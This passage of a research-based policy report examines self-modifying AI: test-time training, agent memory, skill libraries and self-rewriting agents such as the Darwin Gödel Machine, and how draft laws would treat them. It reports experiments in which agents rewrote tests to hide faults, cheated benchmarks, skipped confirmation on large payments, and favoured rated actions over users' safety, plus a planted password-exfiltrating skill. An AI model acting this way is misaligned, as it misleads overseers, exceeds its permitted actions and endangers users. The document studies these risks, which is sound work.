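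The experiment easily meets the IDAIS statement's requirement of human assistance, but it is less clear whether it meets the requirement of approval. The researchers approved the procedure, which doesn't require anyone to approve each self-edit before the model trains on it. People chose when the model changed, but it decided much of the content of each change itself. Someone could have read all 250 self-edits in a round, but probably not all those of a product that wrote one after every conversation. Reading them might not help much either, because a list of true statements about a passage looks harmless and a reviewer can't tell from it what the model will forget.

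Under the British draft bill, writing self-edits would count as generating data to improve AI systems, so the developer's best defence would again be that people had approved the methods in advance. This defence works well for the ARC experiment, where the model could only choose from a menu. It would be much weaker if the self-edit were arbitrary code, because the model could then invent a method nobody had considered.

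SEAL falls well below the computing thresholds in the proposed rules. Testing the self-edits took about six hours per round on two H100 chips. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip, two rounds used at most 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is less than 1% of the draft treaty's lowest threshold. Two chips are also too few to trigger the treaty's monitoring rule. A model with 7 billion parameters would need about 240 trillion training tokens to reach the American pause's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The treaty's research restrictions might still apply if its technical body decided that SEAL was a training method that significantly raises capabilities.

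### Test-time training

SEAL's updates are meant to last once the model is in use. In test-time training, a model's weights also change during use, but usually only for the task at hand. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. For each problem, AlphaProof generated easier problems and trained on them by reinforcement learning. In this form of test-time training, the model resets after each prediction.

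Tandon and colleagues use the idea to handle long texts. A standard Transformer looks back at every earlier token whenever it predicts the next one, so each prediction costs more as the text gets longer. Their model looks back at only the last 8,000 tokens and trains on the text as it reads, which stores some of the older material in its weights. The basic update is:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ_t(W_{t−1})

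W stands for the weights, ℓ_t for the error in predicting token t, and η for the size of the step. The update is ordinary gradient descent, applied while the model is in use. In practice, the model averages over 1,000 tokens before each step, because learning from one token at a time is slow and unstable.

The researchers let only one type of layer change, because updating the others made training unstable. To save computing, they updated these layers only in the last quarter of the network. They put a fixed layer beside each changing one to preserve earlier knowledge. They also prepared the starting weights for this kind of learning. During the original training, the model updated itself on each text, and the training program adjusted the starting weights to reduce the errors that remained after those updates.

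The model also trains on its own writing. After producing 1,000 tokens, it takes a training step on them before continuing. Nobody approves that step, although engineers set the rule it follows.

The largest model had 3 billion parameters. On texts of 128,000 tokens, it predicted the next token slightly better than a standard Transformer that attended to the whole text, and it read them 2.7 times faster. But it was much worse at recalling details. When the researchers hid a passkey in a text of that length, it retrieved the passkey 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the standard Transformer. Training was also 3.4 times slower on the shorter texts that make up most of a model's original training.

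A successor, *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (August 2026), reports over 90% accuracy on a passkey test with texts eight times as long as those used in training. Its models have at most 1.3 billion parameters, a small fraction of the number Composer 2.5 uses for each token.

### Nested Learning and Hope

The parts of a standard Transformer change at two extreme speeds. Its attention mechanism, which looks back at earlier tokens, responds to every new one, while the layers that store most of its long-term knowledge stay fixed after training. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a range of speeds in between. Some blocks of the network update often and soon overwrite what they have learned, while others update rarely and keep it for longer. If a fast block loses something, a slower one may still hold it and pass it back, which the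 researchers hope will reduce catastrophic forgetting.

Their model, Hope, combines these blocks with what they call a self-modifying module. Simpler forms of test-time training use fixed formulas to turn each token into a small training example. Hope's module generates its own training targets and sets the size of each step, and the parts that produce these targets and step sizes also change as the model processes text.

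The researchers trained versions of Hope with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. The larger one averaged 58.0% on tests of language and common sense, against 53.4% for a comparable Transformer and 56.8% for Titans, an earlier Google design. Like the model by Tandon and colleagues, Hope was weaker than the Transformer at exact recall. It found a long random identifier in a 16,000-token text 24.8% of the time, against the Transformer's 40.8%.

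A separate experiment tested forgetting more directly. The researchers converted Llama 3 models by letting some layers update at different speeds, then taught them two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model that learned only from its context got much worse at translating when it had to learn both. The version with three extra levels of memory translated almost as well as the ordinary model had when it learned each language alone. This is encouraging evidence for the design, but a continually learning product would have to absorb years of new material, far more than two languages.

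Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, call Hope a "proof-of-concept" and hope their work will help build "self-improving AI". A regulator might understandably notice that phrase, but whether Hope's changes last depends on how someone builds and runs it. One version of the memory system resets each faster block at the end of its stretch of text. If an operator instead saved the slower blocks between sessions, the same learning rule would produce lasting self-modification.

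### Is learning from context a kind of training?

Behrouz and colleagues classify test-time training as a form of learning from context, because what the model learns disappears when the context does. They also describe a model's original training as learning from a very large context. On this view, there is no clear boundary between training a model and using it.

Some mathematical results support the comparison. *Learning without training* (2025) analyses a simplified model that reads several worked examples and then answers a question. It gives exactly the same answer as a model that never saw the examples but whose weights had taken one step of gradient descent on them:

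W_n = W_0 − η∇L(ω_0)P_z

W_0 denotes the original weights, and ω_0 denotes the part of them that the step concerns. L is the total error on the n examples, and W_n denotes the weights that would have the same effect as reading those examples. P_z depends on the question z.

There are several reasons not to take this too literally. The paper calls its result an existence proof, which shows that a model can work this way but doesn't establish that large commercial models do. *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (2023) explains that an earlier result concerns a simplified form of attention and linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship. P_z depends on the question, so each new question implies a different set of weights, and there is no single updated checkpoint to save. Researchers also have other explanations. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) cites a 2022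 paper by Dai and colleagues that likens learning from context to gradient descent, but also a 2021 paper by Xie and colleagues that explains it as implicit Bayesian inference. Roughly, this means that the examples help the model work out which of the tasks it already knows it is facing.

For a legislator, the more awkward fact is that some layers fit both descriptions exactly. One family of layers, based on what researchers call the delta rule, keeps a table of numbers M and updates it at each token:

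M_t = M_{t−1} − η(M_{t−1}k_t − v_t)k_tᵀ

The layer stores a value v_t under a key k_t, and the update reduces the error in what the table returns for that key. An engineer can describe this as updating a record of the layer's past inputs, or as a step of gradient descent on the layer's weights. Behrouz and colleagues prefer the second description and argue that the layer's temporary numbers are parameters too. According to Tandon and colleagues, developers have tested a related design, Gated DeltaNet, at large scale in the model Kimi Linear.

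### Session-long changes under the proposed bans

The definition of self-modification used here requires a lasting change, so it excludes weight updates that are discarded when a session ends. *A Narrow Path* has no such requirement. It forbids a model from optimising its own parameters, which a model with test-time training does every time it reads a long document. The Beijing red line doesn't require a lasting change either. If "improve itself" includes getting better at predicting one document for ten minutes, a model that does this without explicit approval crosses the line. But an ordinary chatbot also improves temporarily when it learns from examples in its context, and the signatories surely didn't mean to forbid that.

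The British draft is more lenient, since engineers approve the update rule in advance and reading a document would not normally count as AI research. The American pause would be much stricter. If updates that last for a session count as modifications, people could not use a covered model that learns this way. They could still use an equally capable model with ordinary attention, and perhaps give it a memory store that lasts for years.

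Because the updates use gradient descent, each session would count as a very small training run under the draft treaty. By the usual approximation, reading 128,000 tokens with a model of 3 billion parameters takes at most 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 128,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Reaching the approval threshold would take more than 4 million such sessions. Adding up their compute would make little sense, because each session starts from the same weights and its updates are lost when it ends.

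A rule that forbids changes to weights but permits changes to context can forbid temporary learning while permitting learning that lasts. If the coding assistant learned about the local database through test-time training and its weights were then reset, the lesson would be gone the next day. If it wrote the same lesson in its memory store, the lesson would last until someone deleted it.

Developers could also move a function from a model's weights to a separate memory store. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) describes a system that imitates Hope's layered memory without changing any weights. It keeps recent prompts and responses in a medium-term store and copies the frequent or significant ones to a long-term store. In a test with 310 prompts, it found a usable match among its stored entries 47.7% of the time. The mechanism is much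 cruder than Hope's, but it gives an agent fast and slow memory that a rule about weights would not cover.

There is still a reasonable case for treating weights more strictly than text. A user can inspect and delete a text note, but not a lesson stored in updated weights. Changing weights can also produce abilities that context alone does not. In the ARC experiment, the small Llama model solved none of the puzzles when given examples in its context, but many after training on them. In the SQuAD experiment, context worked better. The model understood the passages well when it could read them, but correctly answered fewer than half the questions after SEAL had trained it on them. Neither method is always more powerful, so knowing which one a system uses isn't enough to tell how much it can improve.

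Even a temporary gain could matter if it included a dangerous skill. A model might fail a test of breaking into networks with its released weights, then pass after an hour of training on easier break-ins, much as AlphaProof prepared for hard problems by training on easier ones. Resetting the weights afterwards would not undo a break-in. Testers would therefore have to let such a model adapt before measuring its abilities.

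## Agents that keep memories and build skill libraries

An agent whose weights never change can still learn from three kinds of stored text. Some entries are facts about a user, such as her vegetarian diet. Others are lessons from past tasks, such as the coding assistant's note that the tests need a local database. The rest are reusable procedures or code, such as a script that starts the database. One file can hold all three, but they differ in how much they expand what an agent can do.

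### What ChatGPT and Claude remember about a user

ChatGPT has had a memory since April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, it at first saved short entries during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which reads past chats and selects what to keep. A more capable version from 2026 also rewrites old entries as time passes, so a plan to visit Singapore in July later becomes a record that the user went there.

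Users can read and correct a summary of this memory, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. The list of sources below a response may also be incomplete. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the original. To remove a saved memory fully, a user has to delete the entry, the chat where she first shared the information and any other source that contains it, such as a file. In company accounts, administrators can control whether the feature is available.

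Anthropic changed Claude's memory on 25 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Claude used to rely on a summary of past chats that the software updated once a day. It now writes short files on separate topics during the conversation, and users can read, edit or delete each one, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health or religion, and it never stores certain information, including criminal history and government ID numbers.

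Claude's memory feature is on by default for individuals and off for organisations, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The owner of a company account can't view or edit an employee's entries, but administrators can export them. The system doesn't log the employee's own edits. As with ChatGPT's saved memories, deleting a chat doesn't delete what Claude noted from it.

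Both products save ordinary entries without requiring the user's approval first, so these changes are system-directed, though the user can correct them afterwards. Correcting them is easier in Claude, which shows the user the files themselves, than in ChatGPT, which shows a summary.

Entries of this kind mostly fit the system better to its user. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone asks what to buy to use automatic flash metering with an underwater camera. ChatGPT gives a general checklist without memory, but with memory it recommends a part that fits the camera she owns. ChatGPT could already match parts to cameras, and would have done so without memory if she had typed in her camera's model.

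### How agents write and reuse lessons

Voyager, an early agent that stored procedures, played the video game Minecraft using GPT-4. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), one component chose the next task based on the agent's surroundings and inventory, a second wrote a program to carry it out, and a third checked the result. If the program failed, the agent tried again with the errors and the checker's feedback. If it worked, the agent stored it in a skill library, where later programs could build on it. *Voyager* (2023) presents this as lifelong learning without fine-tuning the model.

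Later agents store advice as well as code. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, give the general mechanism. After each task, the agent condenses its record of the attempt and the feedback into a short entry and adds it to a memory M. For a new task x, it retrieves the relevant entries M(x) and puts them in the context:

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

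Here y is the agent's output and π_θ is the model with weights θ. Since θ never changes, any difference in y comes from the retrieved text.

The main designs differ in what they store and when. *ReasoningBank* (2025) extracts strategies from failures as well as successes, whereas Voyager kept only programs that worked. ReasoningBank also lets the agent make several attempts at a task, because contrasts between attempts produce better lessons, which then guide later attempts in promising directions. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025) gives a model an adaptive memory that it learns from during use. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), or ACE, has a model repeatedly generate attempts, reflect on them and choose what to keep.

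In all these designs, people wrote the procedure for taking notes. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system in which that procedure also evolves. One level of the system develops skills for managing context, and an agent at the level below uses those skills to learn from practice tasks and write the notes. The developers report that the system trained 13.6 times faster than ACE and needed 4.8 times fewer practice attempts to reach a higher training accuracy. Changing text therefore increased the system's capacity to improve.

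### Whether the gains carry over

Stored lessons often help, though not always. In *Learning on the Job*, memory more than doubled one model's success rate on single attempts. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents gained 9.6 percentage points on average on harmless tasks over 100 steps of refining their own skills. But in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried 21 combinations of agents and skill-building methods, and the agents got better at harmless tasks in only 15. An attacker had written half of the tasks they learned from, which may have held some of the agents back.

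Voyager's skill library helped it solve new tasks from scratch in a new Minecraft world, where other methods struggled. This is better evidence of capability growth than a higher score on familiar tasks, which an agent could get just by memorising the answers.

Notes can also carry over to another model, with some loss. *Meta Context Engineering* reports that performance fell when a weaker model used notes from a stronger one, but by 4–7% less than with earlier methods. Under a ban, a developer could therefore replace the model and keep much of what the old one had learned, and an inspector who tested only the new weights would miss it.

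If capability means what the whole system can do in practice, a library that helps with new tasks is capability growth. The objection that the model must have had the ability all along, because it wrote every entry, is partly right. With enough attempts, GPT-4 could presumably have written each of Voyager's programs again. But it wrote them with the help of error messages from the game, which contained information the model didn't have, and later programs built on earlier ones. An agent that must rediscover 50 steps before it can try the next one will often fail where an agent with a library succeeds.

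### The misevolution experiments

An agent that learns from experience can also become less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this misevolution and examine how changes to the agent's model, memory, tools or workflow (the order in which a system's components do their work) can cause it. They say such an agent usually aims to maximise its performance over a series of tasks. That aim does not reward the agent for keeping its safety training intact.

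The first route is retraining. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on self-generated tasks, and all of them had become less safe. The researchers repeated the training for one family, Absolute-Zero, measured safety every ten steps for 200 steps, and found a gradual decline. SEAgent, an agent for operating computers, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before it trained itself, but did neither afterwards.

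For the memory route, a coding agent worked through a standard set of software bugs three times and summarised its strategies. It was then asked to write harmful programs. Without any memory, it had refused 99.4% of these requests. With its own strategies in the context and its weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, succeeded in 20.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter.

A second memory experiment tested whether agents take shortcuts based on past ratings. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their ratings. In one, a medical agent that had earned good ratings for reassurance told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. None of the seven models behaved unsafely in these cases without the memory, but with it, even leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with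 the best past ratings over the user's interests in more than 60% of cases. This is a form of reward hacking, though no training took place. Because people wrote the histories, the result shows that misleading experience can misdirect an agent but gives little evidence of how often an agent would collect such experience by itself.

The researchers therefore also simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent's safety was steady until round 60, when it collapsed. In the previous ten rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Each test used only ten questions, so the exact shape of the safety curve is unreliable, but the logs support this explanation. An operator who checked such an agent every month could miss the one conversation that changed it.

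In one test of tool-making, agents wrote a tool for a harmless task and could then reuse it where security mattered. Eight models acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the 25 cases. In another test, the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.28% of the time. These results are evidence that agents are careless with tools, but not that they became less safe over time, because neither test compares an agent with an earlier version of itself.

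An automatic search improved a coding system's workflow over 20 rounds and ended with a design that looked harmless, in which the system writes three answers and chooses among them. The system's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to pick detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most harmful.

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for each route. For memory, they told the agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules.

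| Route and measure | Before the change | After it | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: coding agent refuses harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: unsafe choices in the 40 cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Tools: Qwen3-235B refuses malicious projects | No comparison | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow: system refuses harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Extra safety training raised one retrained model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before retraining. The researchers also proposed scanning new tools for weaknesses and having a second model recheck each tool before reuse, but did not test this.

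### Later tests of the same effect

One objection to the memory results is that any long prompt might distract a model from its safety training. Zhao and colleagues tested this directly. Their agents built memories from harmless tasks only, using ReasoningBank and an older method, and then received harmful requests. As a control, the researchers removed the memories and lengthened the system prompt by the same amount. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that agents carried out in a web browser, with memories built up during use:

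| Model | No memory | Memory of harmless tasks | Longer prompt, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer prompt made little difference, so the content of the memories must cause the effect. Zhao and colleagues argue that an agent learns to act from records of completed tasks, which contain nothing about when to refuse. The effect grew stronger when agents retrieved more entries, and did not fade over more than 800 steps. Memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

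Some of this decline in safety reflects a gain in ability. The researchers read through household tasks in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18–39% of them, depending on the model, the memory had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output. The agent had previously been "safe" because it couldn't produce a valid command. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* draws a similar conclusion from its refined skills, which made agents better at harmless tasks and more likely to carry out harmful ones. Its agents chose which revisions to keep based on success on harmless tasks, so the selection could not have revealed the problem.

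Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, studied a different mistake in newer models, mostly Anthropic's. In their first experiment, a user told the agent during a minor chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, that it needn't keep asking for confirmation. The agent wrote a note about this, and in a later session it faced a simulated high-stakes task, such as a large payment, where it should have checked first. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the check in fewer than 1% of cases. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66–81% and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the type of task.

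A model rated 599 notes and judged 93% of them broader than what the user had said. For example, a request about one chore became a standing rule. The agent usually did less damage when given the original conversation instead of the notes. But a note's breadth didn't reliably predict how unsafely the agent would act on it, so a person who approved notes by reading them could easily approve ones that led to unsafe actions.

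Lessons about work caused similar trouble. Agents spent ten sessions updating outdated tests for correct code, then met a correct test that had caught a fault in the code, such as one that gave administrator rights to any unknown role. With their notes, the agents hid the fault in 33 of 60 attempts, mostly by rewriting the test to expect the wrong result. Without notes, they never hid it in 15 attempts. On a benchmark where an agent can pass only by cheating, such notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but raised the stronger Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. Other notes did mislead Fable 5. After users complained that soft feedback had hurt them, its notes led it to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments.

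Liang and colleagues chose later tasks where the notes would mislead the agent, and loaded the notes every time. Their figures therefore measure how badly an agent can misapply a note, and rates in ordinary use would be lower. Still, three groups using different agents and tests have found that harmless experience can make an agent less safe even when its weights don't change. That is fairly strong evidence that the effect is real, but not of how large it is in real products.

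It is less clear which kind of memory is safest. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless personal memories also made chatbots more likely to comply with harmful requests, and that systems with detailed records did worse than one that stored more abstract entries. Liang and colleagues, however, mostly found that short notes did more damage than full transcripts. The two studies measured different failures. A summary may drop the conditions on a permission, while a detailed record may supply personal background that makes a harmful request look reasonable. A regulator shouldn't assume either format is safe.

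Mao and colleagues studied a deliberate attack, so their work isn't a replication. For example, a malicious task might ask a coding agent to set up a script that sends passwords to an outside address and save it as the team's standard, and someone might later ask for the standard scripts. All 21 combinations of agents and methods saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried the harm into new, innocent tasks. The researchers' remedy checks each skill when the agent writes it and again when a later task retrieves it, and can only delete or narrow text. On one agent, it cut harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%. That result is more encouraging than those from the simple prompts Shao and colleagues tried, but the remedy also removed some steps that later tasks needed.

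### Does a higher score mean the system has improved itself?

Under the Beijing red line, whether a gain from memory counts as self-improvement should depend on what the score measures. OpenAI tests ChatGPT's memory partly by whether it recalls facts about the user. Almost any working memory raises that score, and counting the rise as self-improvement would forbid an assistant to remember what someone eats. A higher score on tasks and users new to the agent should count. The red line covers an agent's library as well as its model, so Voyager improved itself in the ordinary sense, although GPT-4 stayed the same. The coding assistant's database note is closer to ChatGPT's recall of user facts, because it helps with one project.

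ControlAI's plan would be harder to apply to Voyager. GPT-4 wrote and checked the agent's skills, which is surely a "major role" in improving it. But the skills are doubtful examples of "found systems", since the agent revised each program until it worked and didn't search for the highest score. A library that keeps only the revisions with the best test results, as in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, fits the label better.

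The British draft would probably allow both ChatGPT's memory and an ordinary skill library, because people designed the method and remembering a user's diet is not AI research. *Meta Context Engineering* is at greater legal risk. Its developers approved the outer procedure, but the system designs its own methods of learning, and a prosecutor could call each new method a stage that nobody approved. The draft's separate test for dangerous skills would still apply to any library. The treaty's computing limits would not cover any of these changes.

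None of this would catch the most alarming note in the experiments, "Do not ask for confirmation." The note doesn't make an agent more capable, so a rule against capability growth would rightly not cover it. A rule against every lasting change would cover it, but only by banning memory altogether. A better safeguard is to have the payment software require confirmation for large payments, because no note can switch that off.

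### One user's memory and a library for everyone

If the coding assistant's operator lets every copy write to the same skill library, a lesson the assistant learns with one customer could reach all the others by their next session. At Cursor, a new checkpoint had to pass a set of tests before users received it. A new line in a shared library might not be tested at all, although it could change the behaviour of just as many copies.

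The two cases also differ in who can give approval. With a private memory, the user who switches the feature on can give standing approval, read the entries and delete the bad ones. Most of the consequences fall on her, but other people may depend on the code or the payment she asks for. With a shared library, only the operator can approve an entry, because no customer can do so on behalf of the rest, and many of the people affected may not know the library exists. Anthropic's documentation for its developers' memory tool includes an example in which Claude reads a file of customer-service guidelines supplied by the developer's application. A customer would see that file only if the developer chose to show it.

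A workable rule would therefore treat private memory as routine adaptation and a shared library as a product update. The operator would approve entries before they moved from a private store into the shared one. Reading the entries would be expensive, and it would not be enough, because the breadth of a note was a poor guide to its effects. The operator would also have to test the agent with the whole library loaded, on both harmful requests and useful tasks, because the experiments revealed faults that did not show up on useful tasks alone. A careful company would do roughly the same with a new checkpoint, and a shared library warrants as much care because it can teach every copy of the agent a new skill.

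Private memory can also become shared through model training, without entering a skill library. OpenAI may use chats and memories from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user has turned that setting off. A fact or habit that ChatGPT stored for one person could then influence the weights of a model that everyone uses. An exemption for private memory should end once the memory is used for training.

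## Agents that rewrite their own code and instructions

A skill library gives an agent more to look up without changing the program that runs the agent. Other agents rewrite their own program or the instructions that steer it. Sometimes a research team controls the rewriting, but sometimes the only person in charge is a user who may not know it is happening.

The mildest methods change only a prompt. *GEPA* (2025) presents a program that tests prompts, uses a language model to analyze the results in words, and revises the prompt accordingly. Across six tasks, it did 6% better on average than GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and needed as little as one thirty-fifth of the attempts. It also beat the leading rival method for rewriting prompts by more than 10%. A rule that restricted reinforcement learning but did not cover prompt rewriting would have restricted the less effective method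 on these tasks. Still, prompt rewriting is fairly easy to supervise, because someone can read the new prompt before using it.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, rewrites a whole coding agent. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. In practice, nobody can prove this about most changes to an AI system, since even a tool that looks useful might confuse the model, so the Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test.

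Their software starts with an archive containing one simple agent. For SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real Python projects, this agent consists of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. In each round, the software picks a parent from the archive. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a failed task, then describes one general improvement as a request to a programmer. The parent makes the change, which produces a new agent. The software tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well. It keeps every variant that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores worse than its parent.

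An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solved, and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent that solved half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 if it has no offspring and 0.05 if it has nine. One that solved 20% and has no offspring also has a weight of about 0.05. The formula favours strong agents but also gives more weight to those with few offspring, because a weak variant may contain an idea that proves useful later. The line of descent that led to the best agent on SWE-bench included two variants that scored below their parents.

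After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks in the sample, compared with 20% for the original. This roughly matched OpenHands, a leading human-designed open-source agent, which solved 51% of the same tasks. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ones a good engineer might have made. One variant gained a tool that replaces a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file, and others made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

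The model's weights never changed, so the experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close to the fixed-model test that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proposed. A better scaffold alone more than doubled the system's performance on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training script, but they left that for future work.

### How much of the gain was self-improvement

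The researchers also ran versions of the method with parts removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |

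When the original agent made every change, the process was not recursive, because no improvement could help produce the next one. That version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full method. Ordinary automated search could therefore produce most of the gain, and letting improved agents do the editing added about 11 points. One SWE-bench run of the full method took two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version with a fixed editor. A larger budget for the fixed editor might have narrowed the gap, although its gains tapered off quickly.

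A different figure supports the claim that the agents got better at changing themselves. About 51% of the agents produced by the full method could still edit code, compared with about 33% when the original agent did all the editing. Later agents seem to have been less likely to produce agents that couldn't edit code.

The improvements carried over to other models, but unevenly. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. An inspector who tested both Claude models in the original scaffold would have concluded that the newer one was no better. On Polyglot, however, a scaffold evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini raised the two Claude models' scores by only about one point each. Zhang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the gains generalise, but increases this small seem to be weak evidence. Their better evidence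 is that the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself.

The headline scores warrant caution. On SWE-bench, o1 had access to the benchmark's private tests when it proposed improvements, though the researchers inspected the logs and found no sign that agents had memorised answers. The gain on the full Polyglot benchmark was smaller than the gain on the sample that guided the search. In a separate experiment, some variants raised their score without doing the task.

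The researchers ran everything in isolated environments with time limits, let the agents change only their own Python code, and monitored performance and code changes. They found no harmful behaviour. The archive records which agent produced which, so someone could trace a fault to the change that introduced it and go back to an earlier version. But nobody approved the individual changes, which the software evaluated "without any human intervention", in the researchers' words.

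### Making the improvement procedure editable

Later systems changed how the search works. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the success of all its descendants, not just its own score, and so comes closer to measuring its capacity to improve. Its developers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing this measure of descendants' success exactly would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but a real system must estimate it from the descendants it has tested. Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its tools while working on a task, which removes the pause between building an agent and using it when someone might have reviewed the change.

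Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine still could not edit the human-written instructions that told o1 how to diagnose a failure. The method also relied on the fact that getting better at coding makes an agent better at editing its own code, which is not true of a skill like writing poetry.

To remove this limit, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put the improvement procedure inside the program that the agent can edit. The program consists of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both. The meta agent's first instruction was simply to modify any part of the codebase. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes an earlier system, Gödel Agent, as also making the improvement procedure editable.

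The researchers tested hyperagents on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and on designing rewards to train a simulated robot. Every system started from the same simple agent:

| System after 100 rounds | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagent whose original meta agent makes every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to each domain | 0.590 | 0.348 |
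| Full hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents clearly beat the version with a fixed meta agent, but their lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine could be chance. The result is still useful because nobody had to adapt hyperagents by hand. On coding, they did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine. The starting agent scored zeros because it gave its decisions in the wrong format, so part of the improvement was learning how to submit an answer.

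Some hyperagents added tools for improving themselves. One wrote a program to track scores across generations and kept notes on what had worked. It noted that the previous change had made the agent accept 94% of papers, and the next version tried to correct this.

### Whether the gains compound

Editing the improvement procedure comes closest to recursive self-improvement because a change can make later changes better directly. In the coding assistant's case, it would be the difference between adding a rule about running tests and rewriting the process that decides which rules to add. To measure this ability, the researchers gave a fixed meta agent M a starting task agent A and up to k attempts to improve on it:

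imp@k = (test score of the best new agent) − (test score of A)

The transfer test used a new domain, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original meta agent achieved a median imp@50 of 0.0, while hyperagents that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks achieved 0.630. Transferring only their meta agents gave 0.620, and transferring only their task agents gave 0.100. The hyperagents therefore carried over mostly their skill at making improvements. Here too the starting agent used the wrong format, so the gain overstates how much the grading itself improved.

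The evidence that such gains build on each other is much weaker. The researchers let the transferred hyperagents keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, and the best ones scored 0.640. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610, and the difference was not statistically significant. Experience in other domains seems to have helped the agents improve sooner without raising the score they could eventually reach. The transferred agents had also reached 0.630 after only 50 rounds with a fixed meta agent, so 150 more rounds and the freedom to edit the procedure added only 0.010. Zhang and colleagues point out that improvement gets harder at higher scores, which may explain some of this. They also write that their results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

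No one knows yet whether a longer run of the Darwin Gödel Machine would keep improving. Better models might propose better changes, but they also need less scaffolding on current coding benchmarks, so there is less to gain from searching for better scaffolding.

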